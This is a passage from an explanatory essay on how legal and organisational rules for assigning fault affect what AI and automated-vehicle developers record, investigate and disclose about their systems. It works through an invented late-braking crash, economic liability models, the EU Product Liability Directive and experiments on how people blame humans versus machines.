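# How fault attribution rules shape the safety data AI developers choose to collect

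## Who is at fault, and what a developer writes down

When a person and an AI system both contribute to an accident, a fault attribution rule decides which of them has to answer for it. The rule may be a legal doctrine, a condition in a reporting law, a clause in a contract or a category in a company's own incident database. The companies that build AI systems hold most of the safety data about them: logs, test results, investigation findings, and records of incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not). Lawyers, economists and safety researchers disagree about how the rules affect this data. Some expect a company to learn less about its system's failures when fault is at stake, and others expect it to learn more.

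### A late brake at a red light

In an invented case, a car steers and brakes for itself on a city street while the person in the driver's seat watches the road. Another driver runs a red light and crosses its path. The automated car brakes half a second later than it could have, the person does not brake at all, and the cars collide. Nobody goes to hospital and no air bag deploys, but the other car is towed away.

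This is a mixed incident, because the conduct of at least one person and one AI system contributed to the outcome. The person in the seat is the operator, who supervises the system. The driver who ran the light is a counterparty, someone outside the system who is involved in the incident.

Engineers sort driving automation into numbered levels. For US crash data the definitions that count are those in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the order under which companies report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver must stay fully and continuously engaged. A Level 4 system does all the driving within certain limits, and anyone inside is a passenger. The invented car is at Level 2, which makes it a supervised car; a Level 4 car is driverless. (There is a wrinkle.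 A prototype that its maker intends to be driverless counts as an automated driving system under the order even while a safety driver sits at the wheel. From the pavement the two cars would look alike.)

### Five choices, from the log to the repair

Months before the collision, the developer's engineers chose what the car would log. To explain a late brake, they need to know when the cameras detected the crossing car, when the software predicted that it would not stop, and when the brake command went out. They can establish who was in charge just from whether the system was on and whether the operator touched the pedals or the wheel. A company that expects to argue about the operator's fault, or the other driver's, can therefore keep a log that is sufficient for that argument but doesn't show where the half-second delay occurred.

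Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, consider the same choice for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in software on their own. They recommend that developers keep the inputs and outputs of every component, the model's written reasoning, and a record of what changed between versions. By their account, Anthropic's terms provided for keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if the company detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers an agreement to retain nothing by default. Privacy and storage costs are good reasons for short retention. But if the model made a mistake when the user had not violated the policies and no investigation was under way, the default period still applied.

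The company may not find out about a collision. The car may transmit nothing if no air bag deploys, and the operator may not call if he thinks he should have braked himself or if the other driver has already admitted running the light. Under NHTSA's order, a company has notice once information reaches it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if nobody has verified the facts. But it doesn't have to report a crash it never hears about, and small crashes are the easiest to miss.

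Suppose this file does get through, and an analyst has to pick a category for it. "Other road user at fault", "operator failed to intervene" and "late braking" are all true, but in most companies probably only the last would get the file sent to the people who write the braking software. Coarse labels lose information even when nobody is trying to shift blame. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes involving the same automated vehicle, one following unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign, which a crude scheme would file together as collisions with similar injuries.

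Whether anybody investigates a crash depends heavily on who is labelled at fault. If the label names the other driver, the file can go to a claims handler, whose work ends once it is clear who pays. An engineer would replay the log with earlier braking and check whether the cars still collide. Ezell and colleagues take the idea of a "chain of causes" from accident research. They sort the causes into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as what the system encounters) and cognitive errors (observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act). Under this scheme, the driver who ran the light is a contextual factor. He is part of the explanation, but the engineer still has to ask why the software recognised him late.

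Whom the company blames also affects what it repairs and discloses. If it decides the supervisor was at fault, it will tend to add a louder alert, a stricter attention monitor or another line in the manual. Those changes may well help, but they may also leave the operator as what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. If the company decides the other driver was at fault, it has nothing to repair, since it does not control other people's driving. Either way, the software still brakes half a second late at the next red light. A company that never looked for late braking has no finding to disclose, and even one that did look, as Ezell and colleagues point out, has poor incentives to share some of what it found.

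### What a court means by fault

Tort law deals with compensation for injuries, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out its main US categories. In a negligence case, the injured person must ordinarily prove that the defendant owed a duty, breached it (for instance, by acting carelessly), and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm it caused even if it was careful. In products liability, the best-known form of strict liability, the injured person must show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury, but need not show that the seller was careless.

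In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, Ramakrishnan describes products liability as a mix of stricter rules and rules that resemble negligence. He adds that US courts have not settled whether AI models and other software are "products".

Strict liability requires a court to know less than negligence does, and for safety data that is the useful difference between them. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), an economist's summary of the theory, notes that under strict liability a court only has to observe the harm. Under negligence it also has to observe how much care the defendant took and work out how much would have been right. So a negligence suit over the late brake is largely a dispute about the developer's testing records and engineering decisions, most of which a strict liability suit can in principle do without.

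Under comparative negligence, the claimant's own conduct also counts. Suppose the driver who ran the light sues over $20,000 of losses, and a jury puts 70 percent of the fault on him and 30 percent on the developer. Under the "pure" version of the rule, he recovers 30 percent, or $6,000. The law firm Motley Rice lists California and New York among the states that use this version. Other states use a modified version with a threshold. In Florida, since 2023, a claimant who is more than 50 percent at fault generally recovers nothing, according to Barnes Walker's *Comparative Negligence in Florida*.

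A lawyer who foresees that result will probably decline the case, and then nobody compels the developer to hand over the braking log. But the threshold would not block a claim by a blameless passenger in the other car, and her lawyer could demand the same log.

### Fault outside the courtroom

Courts see few accidents and see them late. Reporting laws cover more of them, and each law has a trigger, the condition that makes an incident reportable. Some triggers depend on an accusation. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that under the older US early-warning rules, a manufacturer need not report even a fatal crash unless a third party claims or alleges a defect. If everyone at the scene blames the driver who ran the light, no report follows. The 2025 order requires a report, whether or not anyone alleges a defect, if the automated system was on at any point between 30 seconds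 before the crash and the end of it and the crash meets a severity test.

The invented crash still doesn't have to be reported, because for a supervised car the order covers only crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital for treatment, a struck pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an air bag deployment. If the same car had been driverless, the company would have had to report the crash within five days simply because a vehicle was towed. Whether a crash must be reported can therefore depend on how the company classifies its own system, and NHTSA has found that companies reporting under earlier versions of the order sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and the reverse.

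Contracts and terms of use assign fault before anything has happened. AI developers owe a general duty of reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, as an analysis in Lawfare explains, but a contract can limit that duty in some cases. Terms that require the operator to watch the road at all times may therefore help shift a loss from the company to its customer. They do little against the driver who ran the light, because that driver never agreed to them. Contracts can also govern the data directly, as a zero-retention agreement does.

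That leaves the company's own incident categories, which outsiders rarely see. An analyst may assign a crash to one of them within days, even if no court or regulator ever looks at it. The category does not have to match who is legally at fault. In the invented case, a jury might put most of the fault on the other driver, and the terms of use might make the operator responsible for watching. The reporting order would not require anyone to report the crash, but the company could still file it under late braking.

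### Who should pay, and what could have prevented the harm

Who is at fault for a crash and what caused it are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. In the invented case, most people would say that the driver who ran the light should pay. But earlier braking by the software or the operator might also have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

In Shavell's model, the injurer spends *x* on care and the victim spends *y*. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*, *y*), falls as either of them takes more care, and *h* is the harm an accident causes. Society's total expected cost is *x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*h*. In the cases he considers, this total is smallest when both parties take some care. A liability rule decides who bears *h*, but both parties could have lowered *p* whichever rule applies.

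Shavell also argues that compensation cannot be the main justification for liability, because insurance can compensate victims far more cheaply. By the estimates he cites, the legal system consumes a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. He concludes that if liability did nothing to reduce risk, it would be better to drop it and rely on insurance. The economic case for liability therefore rests on prevention, and it would be a serious objection if the rules for who pays kept developers from learning how to prevent the next accident. In practice, though, whoever expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find out how to prevent them. Some reformers want to use that incentive. Matthew Wansley, for example, proposes "contact responsibility," under which an automated-vehicle company would pay for every crash in which its vehicle makes contact, whoever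 was at fault.

### The claim and its rival

This section examines the claim that a rule putting fault on the operator, the user or the counterparty causes the developer to record, investigate and disclose less about its own system, and to repair it less. The developer may stop looking for problems because someone else has taken the blame, in which case more developer liability should help. Or it may avoid looking because it fears being blamed itself, in which case more liability could make things worse.

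Ramakrishnan argues that developers have reason to fear investigating their systems' risks. He grants that a developer that investigates can later cite that work as proof of reasonable care. But the same records give a plaintiff's lawyer evidence that the system caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger. This makes punitive damages possible, which are awarded on top of the victim's compensation to punish the defendant.

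The rival view is that the threat of being found at fault makes firms keep better records and reveals facts that would otherwise stay hidden. The best evidence for this view comes from medicine. In *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, Schwartz (2013) observed that neither side had offered much evidence, so she surveyed members of a national association of risk managers and interviewed 35 people responsible for risk and patient safety in hospitals. Most said that information from lawsuits had helped them find and address errors, including some that their internal reporting systems had missed. They also said hospitals were becoming more open about error, despite the threat of lawsuits.

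That is evidence against the fear argument, but it has weaknesses. Only 413 of more than 5,000 members answered the survey, and they were describing their own institutions. The participants also partly credited the new openness to laws that keep hospitals' internal discussions of error confidential. Because the hospitals faced the threat of liability but had some legal protection from it, their experience does not isolate the effect of the threat.

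Being sued does not make every organisation learn. Schwartz (2015), in *Introspection Through Litigation*, explains that executives can learn about their own organisation from the complaints and compelled documents in a lawsuit, because nurses or patrol officers often know of problems first and the information does not reach the top. Yet she found that most hospitals make some effort to learn from the suits against them, while few police departments do. She argues that to learn from lawsuits, an organisation must want to improve, regard lawsuits as informative, and employ people who can analyse them. Whether AI developers are more like hospitals or police departments is an empirical question.

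Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the dispute. Economic models show the direction of incentives under stated assumptions, but not how strongly real firms respond. Experiments can hold the facts of an accident fixed and test whether people blame the human or the machine, which matters because jurors and incident analysts make similar judgments. Crash reports show what companies file under a given reporting trigger, and a change in the trigger can show what they stop filing, although an unreported crash looks the same in the data as one that never happened. Accident investigations are detailed enough to compare the first explanation with the later one, but they mostly cover severe crashes. Interviews with practitioners are the most likely way to learn about internal categories, if the practitioners are candid. The AI incidents and disclosure rules of 2025 and 2026 concern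 the frontier developers themselves, but they are recent, and much of what outsiders know about the incidents comes from the companies involved.

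## What economic theory predicts about looking for risk

Testing an AI system costs money, and a bad result usually costs the firm more than the test did. Economists have modelled when a firm will test anyway. They compare what the firm expects to pay if it knows about a danger with what it expects to pay if it does not, and the liability rule affects both amounts.

### When a firm pays to find out

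In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) considered a firm that does not know whether its activity is risky. The firm can find out at a fixed cost, for instance by running extra laboratory tests, and then decides how much care to take.

In a hypothetical case, a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its braking software has a fault. Faulty software would cause $10 million of harm, and sound software none. A repair costs $3 million and would cut the harm from faulty software to $2 million. Without testing, the developer is better off not repairing the software, because the expected harm is $2 million (20 percent of $10 million), which is less than the cost of the repair. If the developer tests, it will repair the software only if it is faulty. The repair and the remaining harm would total $5 million, with a 20 percent chance of occurring,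 or $1 million on average. Testing cuts the expected total from $2 million to $1 million, so the knowledge is worth $1 million before subtracting the cost of the test.

*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) gives a general formula for the value of information about risk. A firm spends *x* on care, an accident has probability *p*(*x*), and the damage *d* is either small or large. A firm that doesn't know which damage it faces chooses *x* to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*d* using the average damage, while a firm that knows can choose the best *x* for each level. The value of information is the minimum total for the uninformed firm minus the average of the minimum totals for the informed firm. It can't be negative, because the informed firm can always choose the same *x* it would have chosen without the information.

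Now suppose the test costs either $0.4 million or $1.2 million. Society gains from the cheap test and loses on the expensive one. The table shows the developer's expected cost of testing, repair and damages.

| Liability rule | Test costs $0.4m | Test costs $1.2m |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2.0m without the test, $1.4m with it: tests | $2.0m without, $2.2m with: does not test |
| Negligence, by what the developer knew | $0 without, $1.0m with: does not test | $0 without, $1.8m with: does not test |
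| Negligence, by what it ought to have known | $2.0m without, $1.0m with: tests | $0 without, $1.8m with: does not test |
| Negligence, by what was true in hindsight | $2.0m without, $1.0m with: tests | $2.0m without, $1.8m with: tests |

Under strict liability the developer bears every cost that society bears, so it makes the choice society would want at either price.

Under negligence, the developer's incentive to test depends on what knowledge the court assumes when it judges the developer's conduct. *Learning by Negligence* (Goeschl and Pfrommer, 2015) lists four versions of the rule that Shavell compared. If the court considers only what the developer actually knew, a developer that skips the test pays nothing, because leaving the software alone was reasonable for a company that did not know about the fault. If the court judges by hindsight, the developer tests too much. Once it has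 found and repaired the fault, it has met the standard and the victims bear the remaining $2 million of harm, so the test saves the developer more than it saves society. Kaplow and Shavell found the same excess when they modelled firms that buy legal advice about the harm they might do. The other two versions hold the developer to the knowledge that was worth acquiring, and both lead it to the right choice.

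US courts at least aim for that standard. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2014 Pennsylvania decision under which a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug despite having "actual or constructive knowledge" that nobody should take it. Constructive knowledge means what the company ought to have known.

A claimant may struggle to prove what a missing test would have shown, and the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this will defeat many claims against AI developers. Even if a claimant proves that the developer should have tested more, she must also prove that more testing would have prevented her injury, which is hard because AI models are opaque. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax this requirement when the carelessness is plain. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain chose not to search for a crewman who had gone overboard and whom the crew had last seen more than five hours earlier.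 Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court of appeals still required the defendant to pay full damages. If courts treat AI developers the same way, the third row of the table describes the developers' incentives. If not, the second row is closer, and developers benefit from not knowing about risks.

In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, a firm that can buy insurance may refuse free information about its own risk. A firm that knows nothing about its risk can buy cover at a premium that reflects average damage. If it investigates, it will pay either a low premium or a high one, so investigating is a gamble. A risk-averse firm may prefer the certainty of the average premium, under strict liability as well as negligence. Bajtelsmit and Thistle point out that insurers commonly renew liability policies every year and can raise the premium after a loss, which restores some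 of the incentive to investigate. Risk aversion is also a more natural assumption for a doctor than for a large technology company, so the result probably matters most for small developers and for the hospitals and fleet owners that use AI systems.

### Silence and what buyers make of it

So far, this section has covered developers that keep their findings private. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) asked how testing changes when firms must publish what they learn.

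A firm is considering a $1 million test of its product's safety. There is a 70 percent chance of good news, which would bring in $3 million of extra profit, and a 30 percent chance of bad news, which would cost $7 million in lost sales. If the firm must publish either result, the expected gain of $2.1 million and the expected loss of $2.1 million cancel out, so on average the firm loses the $1 million it paid for the test. If it can withhold bad news, it keeps the expected gain and avoids the loss, so the test earns it $1.1 million on average. A law that requires disclosure can therefore discourage the firm from testing, which leaves no results to publish.

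The example leaves out two things. The first is that buyers may be suspicious of silence. Suppose they mark down any silent firm by $1 million. The markdown applies both to a firm that tests and hides a bad result and to a firm that never tests. Testing gives a firm a 70 percent chance of avoiding the markdown, so its advantage over not testing rises from $1.1 million to $1.8 million.

The other omission is the value of fixing the fault. Suppose the firm can repair the product for $2 million, and publishing both the fault and the repair costs it only $1 million in sales. A bad result then costs the firm $3 million instead of $7 million, and it gains $0.2 million on average from testing even if it must publish everything. Whether compulsory disclosure discourages testing therefore depends a good deal on the cost of repair. Software is often cheaper to repair than a car part, though a fault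 that comes from a model's training may not be.

In the full model, each firm sells a different product with an expected harm *h* that nobody knows at first. The firm can learn *h* for a price that varies from firm to firm. Buyers purchase if the product is worth more to them than its price plus the harm they expect. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm that has learned *h* publishes it only if it is lower than E(*h*|*N*), the harm that buyers expect from a silent firm. That expectation has to be right on average, so

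E(*h*|*N*) = *q*E(*h*) + (1 − *q*)E(*h* | *h* ≥ E(*h*|*N*)),

where *q* is the proportion of silent firms that never tested. The first term covers these ignorant firms, whose products are of average risk, and the second covers firms that are hiding something.

Polinsky and Shavell explain that a firm with a bad result can stay silent because some silent firms don't know their risk, and it can hide among them. This departs from an older argument that silence could not last, because the safest silent firm would disclose its risk to distinguish itself, then the next safest, until only the worst were left.

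Polinsky and Shavell conclude that firms test more when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm that tests can expect to earn more because it may hide a bad result, and a firm that doesn't test earns less because buyers suspect it of hiding one. Buyers hear more good news but none of the bad, so either rule can be better for society. They could not find a simple condition that determines which.

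Compulsory disclosure also looks better in the model than in the $1 million example. Even a firm that must publish everything benefits from a test, because it can set a price that suits the true risk. If demand is linear, the test is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society.

Compulsory disclosure would clearly be better if a regulator could also order the right tests. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do this, and they give examples of how narrow testing rules can be. US manufacturers had to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for anyone heavier, and they had to expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes but not test whether its smoke was toxic.

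### What changes when the firm is liable

Polinsky and Shavell find that the result is the same under negligence. Firms take the care that the law requires, so courts don't find them liable and buyers bear the harm themselves. Buyers still want to know the risk, and firms still want to hide bad results. Firms therefore learn more about the risk if they are allowed to keep their findings to themselves.

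Under strict liability, the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Buyers expect full compensation, so they don't need to know how dangerous the product is, and bad news doesn't reduce sales. The firm still has a reason to test, because *h* is now one of its costs and it wants to price the product accordingly.

The result for negligence depends on the simplifying assumption that the firm chooses its level of care before it learns *h*, so a test can inform buyers but can't lead to a safer product. In Shavell's 1992 model, the firm learns first and then decides how careful to be, and the model has no buyers. The pessimistic result about disclosure therefore applies best to information that only helps people choose between products. A finding that an engineer can act on is closer to the 1992 model, where the result depends on whether the court will hold the developer to what it should have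 known.

Courts can also mistakenly find a careful firm negligent, contrary to the prediction that this never happens. Shavell allows for such mistakes in his later survey of liability theory. A developer that might lose a case despite its care has some interest in reducing harm and in being able to prove that it was careful.

The prediction changes again if users can also prevent accidents. Full compensation would make them careless, so Polinsky and Shavell add a defence of contributory negligence, under which the firm owes nothing to a user who failed to take proper care. They find that the firm then wants to publish even unfavourable findings about risk. It still pays when a careful user is hurt, and it loses sales if using the product safely is a burden. Telling users exactly where the danger lies reduces both costs. A carmaker in this position would want operators to know that its software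 brakes late for crossing traffic, so that they watch junctions closely and can relax a little elsewhere.

On this account, putting some fault on the operator helps get safety data disclosed, the opposite of what one would expect from the idea of a moral crumple zone. But this works only if the firm still pays when a careful operator is hurt. If the terms of use require constant attention and courts treat every missed intervention as the operator's fault, the firm rarely pays and loses much of its reason to warn anyone.

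The model also assumes that everyone who might be hurt is a customer, which limits how well it applies to mixed incidents. The driver who crosses the junction bought nothing from the carmaker, and the danger to him doesn't reduce its sales unless its customers care about strangers. Buyers therefore put little pressure on the carmaker to protect a counterparty. More of the incentive has to come from liability, and the counterparty's own fault can weaken that too.

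### The case that ignorance pays

Lawyers had been making a similar argument from experience. Ramakrishnan draws on two articles from 1997 about toxic products. Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* discussed the perverse incentives created by requiring victims to prove causation. Margaret Berger's *Eliminating General Causation* explained why a corporation might rationally conclude that testing and disclosing were against its interests. Berger wanted to remove the requirement to prove general causation, which means proving that a substance can cause the kind of harm in question.

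AI developers have the same reasons to fear testing. Plaintiffs can obtain a worrying test result through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, and they often could not prove causation without it. A company that never ran the test has no result to hand over and is less exposed to punitive damages, unless a court decides that the company should have run the test.

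This seems to conflict with Shavell's finding that strict liability gives firms the right incentive to learn. The two accounts differ on whether victims can prove what hurt them without the company's help. In Shavell's model, the firm pays whenever it causes harm, whereas in a toxic tort case it pays only if someone can trace the harm to it.

If victims need a company's records to prove what caused an accident, a company under strict liability can be better off not keeping them, even when they cost nothing and would halve the chance of an accident. Suppose an AI system has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident, and detailed records of how people use it would help engineers reduce that to 1 percent. If victims can prove the cause 90 percent of the time with or without the records, keeping them cuts the company's expected liability from 1.8 percent of the harm to 0.9 percent. But if victims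 can prove the cause only 30 percent of the time without the records, keeping them raises the company's expected liability from 0.6 percent of the harm to 0.9 percent.

Road crashes are close to the first case if liability depends only on whether the car made contact, as it would under Wansley's contact responsibility, because witnesses and a dented door can establish contact. If the claimant has to show that the software braked late, she needs the car's log, and the crash is then more like a toxic tort.

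Ramakrishnan's own example involves open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. A developer can instead keep the weights and let customers send requests to its servers, where it can log what they ask for. Suppose a criminal uses the model in a cyberattack. If the developer kept the weights, its logs may show what happened. If it released them, the victims will find it hard to prove which model the criminal used. The developer therefore has a legal incentive to choose open release, even where it knows that open release carries a greater risk of misuse. (Open weights also have benefits, including for outside safety research, which Ramakrishnan acknowledges.)

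He doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Evidence that a developer behaved badly would still expose it to punitive damages and to larger awards for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish these extra damages, but he thinks that would have a serious drawback, since ordinary compensation can be too low to make companies careful. Strict liability also makes evidence of causation more dangerous to the developer, because the victim has less left to prove. And under negligence, a developer that picks the riskier form of release without a good reason is more likely to lose in court. Strict liability removes this disincentive, which works against the advantage of having no logs.

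His other objection concerns harms too large for any developer to pay for. He imagines a company with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1 percent chance of disaster, but one disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability either would bankrupt the company, so it has no reason to prefer the smaller. Under negligence, extra precautions might persuade a jury that the company was careful, and so save it from bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's general counsel can tell its executives that good testing will protect them in a negligence case. Under strict liability, the lawyer loses that argument and may have less influence over the people who build and sell the product.

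These are good reasons to doubt that strict liability would be enough, but they don't show that negligence is better at getting companies to keep records. The open-weights argument works only if a court can recognise and penalise the riskier choice, and victims must first trace the attack to the model. Ramakrishnan himself concludes that the incentive to avoid evidence is worse under strict liability in one respect and worse under negligence in another, and that any form of liability for damages will tend to create it. He proposes that the law require developers to investigate.

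He also thinks the problem is worse for AI than for drugs or cars, because regulators can demand tests from drug and car makers. He warns against assuming that AI developers are purely self-interested or that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers. The argument shows what a lawyer might advise a self-interested company to do, but not how often companies follow the advice.

### What lawsuits bring out

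In the 1990s, groups of physicians in several countries lobbied to have malpractice claims judged under strict liability, even though this would have made the claims against them easier to win. Jacob and Shapira, in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), suggest that the physicians feared for their reputations more than their money, since insurers usually paid the damages. In a negligence case, unlike a strict liability one, the lawyers have to establish what the defendant knew and when, whether he could have prevented the harm, and how he compares with others in his profession.

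Patients, customers, journalists and regulators can all use the findings of a negligence case. If a court finds that a surgeon's hands shake, they have good evidence about how her next operation will go. If they know only that a patient was hurt, they cannot tell whether the surgeon was bad or unlucky.

A case can have this effect without reaching a verdict. In a series that won a Pulitzer Prize in 2008, the *Chicago Tribune* exposed dangerous cribs and car seats with the help of sworn testimony and documents from parents' lawsuits. The manufacturers had settled those cases, but reporters could still get the documents. These were products liability cases, but Jacob and Shapira explain that courts often decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits, so lawyers examine the manufacturer's choices much as they would in a negligence case.

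Vehicle recalls offer some evidence that such work leads to repairs. In *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (2016), Conor Dwyer Reynolds reported empirical evidence that private litigators' investigations played a direct part in starting recalls. He argued that the risk-benefit test encourages these investigations, because a claimant who has to criticise a design will usually hire an engineer to study it. A company may skip a similar study once it has blamed the driver. But a claimant's engineer who finds a defect in a US car can report it to a regulator that can require a recall. Reynolds's result may not apply to AI products that have no such regulator.

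Ramakrishnan, who cites Reynolds, accepts that negligence suits reveal information, but he doubts that claimants need to be forced to look for it. He expects their lawyers to investigate anyway, because evidence of bad conduct increases the damages. He also thinks it unfair to make an injured person with a good case pay for an expensive investigation that benefits everyone else. Where an AI model has plainly malfunctioned, he would let the claimant reach a jury without further proof of carelessness.

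Early lawsuits over chatbots support Ramakrishnan on this. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week before it released the model he used. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and the model had passed. Ramakrishnan found that each developer defended itself by saying it had taken reasonable precautions, and that none argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. A company needs records of its tests to make that defence convincing, which gives it a reason to run some tests, but may also encourage it to run only those it expects to pass.

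Jacob and Shapira acknowledge several limits to their theory. A dispute between two private individuals may interest nobody else. Courts make mistakes, which may lead the market to punish a good firm. Doctors who fear for their reputations may order needless treatment or avoid difficult patients. The parties may also settle on condition that the documents stay secret, in which case society pays for a long inquiry into fault and learns little from it.

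The argument that lawsuits reveal information is mostly about information the defendant already has. A claimant's lawyer can obtain a test report, question the engineer who wrote it, and sometimes hire an expert to do a new test, but she can't recover an input that the car never logged. Lawsuits can therefore reveal existing information and still discourage companies from gathering more. Discovery works like a compulsory disclosure rule that applies after someone has been hurt, and it has the drawback Polinsky and Shavell identified, which is that a company that expects to hand over its bad results has less reason to produce them. Which effect is larger depends on how much the company needs to know for its own purposes. A developer that can't sell a driverless car without knowing why it brakes late will investigate late braking even if its lawyers object. It has much less commercial reason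 to study rare harms to people who aren't its customers.

Economists have found other informational advantages in negligence. Feess and Wohlschlegel (2006), in *Liability and information transmission*, show that a standard of care can inform less knowledgeable firms about accident costs. Goeschl and Pfrommer consider risks that no laboratory test can reveal. In their model, society discovers whether a new technology is dangerous only if enough people use it in an early period. Strict liability may deter so many of them that nobody finds out. A well-designed negligence rule lets some of them go ahead, and everyone else learns from their experience whether the technology is safe. In the meantime, people outside the industry may bear the harm. The public also has to be able to see the harm and connect it to the technology. A collision is usually visible, but bad advice from a chatbot or a subtle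 error in a hospital's software may not be.

### Making a missing record expensive

If companies avoid records because records help the other side, the law can try to make the lack of a record costly as well.

US courts already punish parties that destroy evidence. A company that can reasonably foresee a lawsuit must preserve the relevant records. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to make up for the harm. If the judge finds that the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party, or may decide the case against it.

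This rule gives a company a strong reason to keep a log after a serious crash but only a weak reason to create one, because it doesn't apply to data that the car never recorded. It also generally doesn't apply to data that the company deleted on a routine schedule before it had any reason to expect a claim. Fault matters indirectly, by changing whether the company expects a claim. If the other driver admits at the roadside that he ran the light, the company may reasonably expect no lawsuit and can delete the log when its retention period ends.

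The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it may not reach every open-weight model. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones.

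A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, or that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, particularly because the technology is complex, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

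In the calculation about usage records, the company did better without them because victims could then prove the cause only 30 percent of the time. If the presumptions raised that figure to 60 percent, the company's expected liability without records would rise to 1.2 percent of the harm. With records it would still be 0.9 percent, so the company would do better to keep them. It would also need them to rebut a presumption. For example, the passenger in the crossing car could argue that the braking system was complex and that late braking likely contributed to her injury, and a company that had logged little would have little evidence to rebut her claim.

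Under the directive, a manufacturer can generally escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Because the test is what anyone could have discovered, a company gains nothing by choosing not to look. This resembles the versions of negligence that gave developers the right incentive in Shavell's comparison.

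The duty to disclose still leaves gaps because it covers evidence that a company has at its disposal. The presumption that follows a refusal therefore penalises a company for withholding evidence, but not for failing to run a test. Only the provision on excessive difficulty helps much when tests are missing, and a claimant must still find enough evidence to show that a defect is likely. People who don't know that software was involved also won't ask for disclosure.

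Courts could also reward openness directly. Artigot, Ganuza and colleagues (2016) argue in *Product liability should reward firm transparency* that the standard a firm must meet should depend on how open it is about quality and safety, even if this reveals nothing about whether the particular product was defective. The directive mostly relies on penalties instead. It covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so its effect on what developers log is still a prediction.

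## Experiments on whom people blame

A developer's gain from studying its own system depends on how much it expects to pay after an accident. In a US injury case, a jury may decide that amount. Psychologists have tested how ordinary people divide blame between a person and a machine. Participants usually read a short invented accident (a vignette) and rate each party's blame from 0 to 100.

### When the driver and the car both fail

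In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) reported three studies of cars with two drivers. The published version (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) includes five studies. The primary driver drives, and the secondary driver watches and is supposed to step in if the primary driver makes a mistake. Either can be a human or a machine. A machine that drives under human supervision resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and a machine that supervises a human driver resembles Toyota's Guardian.

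In a "bad intervention", the primary driver holds a safe course and the secondary driver swerves and kills a pedestrian, so only the secondary driver has erred. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver keeps going towards a pedestrian and the secondary driver fails to swerve away, so both have erred. The late brake at the red light is close to a missed intervention, because the software reacted late and the operator did not react.

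For Study 1, the team recruited 786 US residents through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. After a bad intervention, the driver who had erred scored about 64 points higher than the one who hadn't, and whether that driver was the human or the machine made no reliable difference. After a missed intervention, the human scored about 17 points higher than the machine. Study 2 produced nearly the same gap.

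Most of this gap seems to come from leniency towards the machine. When one machine supervised another, participants gave the primary machine 68 points for a missed intervention. When a human supervised it, they gave it 57 for the same conduct. In Study 2 a fully automated car scored 76, and one with a human supervisor scored 60. A developer could therefore expect people to blame its car less if it put a human in the seat, even if the software stayed exactly as it was. (Participants in the early version rated humans and machines as equally competent, so they were not excusing the machine as the weaker driver.)

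The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In the last two studies, participants read about a missed intervention in a mock newspaper article. Among 375 Mechanical Turk workers, the human scored about 11 points higher than the machine. The gap was only 2.6 points among 2,000 people whom the polling company YouGov matched to the US population, the sample most like a jury pool. The two studies used the same set-up two months apart, so the difference probably comes from who took part. The smaller gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, and 33 of 40 demographic subgroups also gave the human the higher score.

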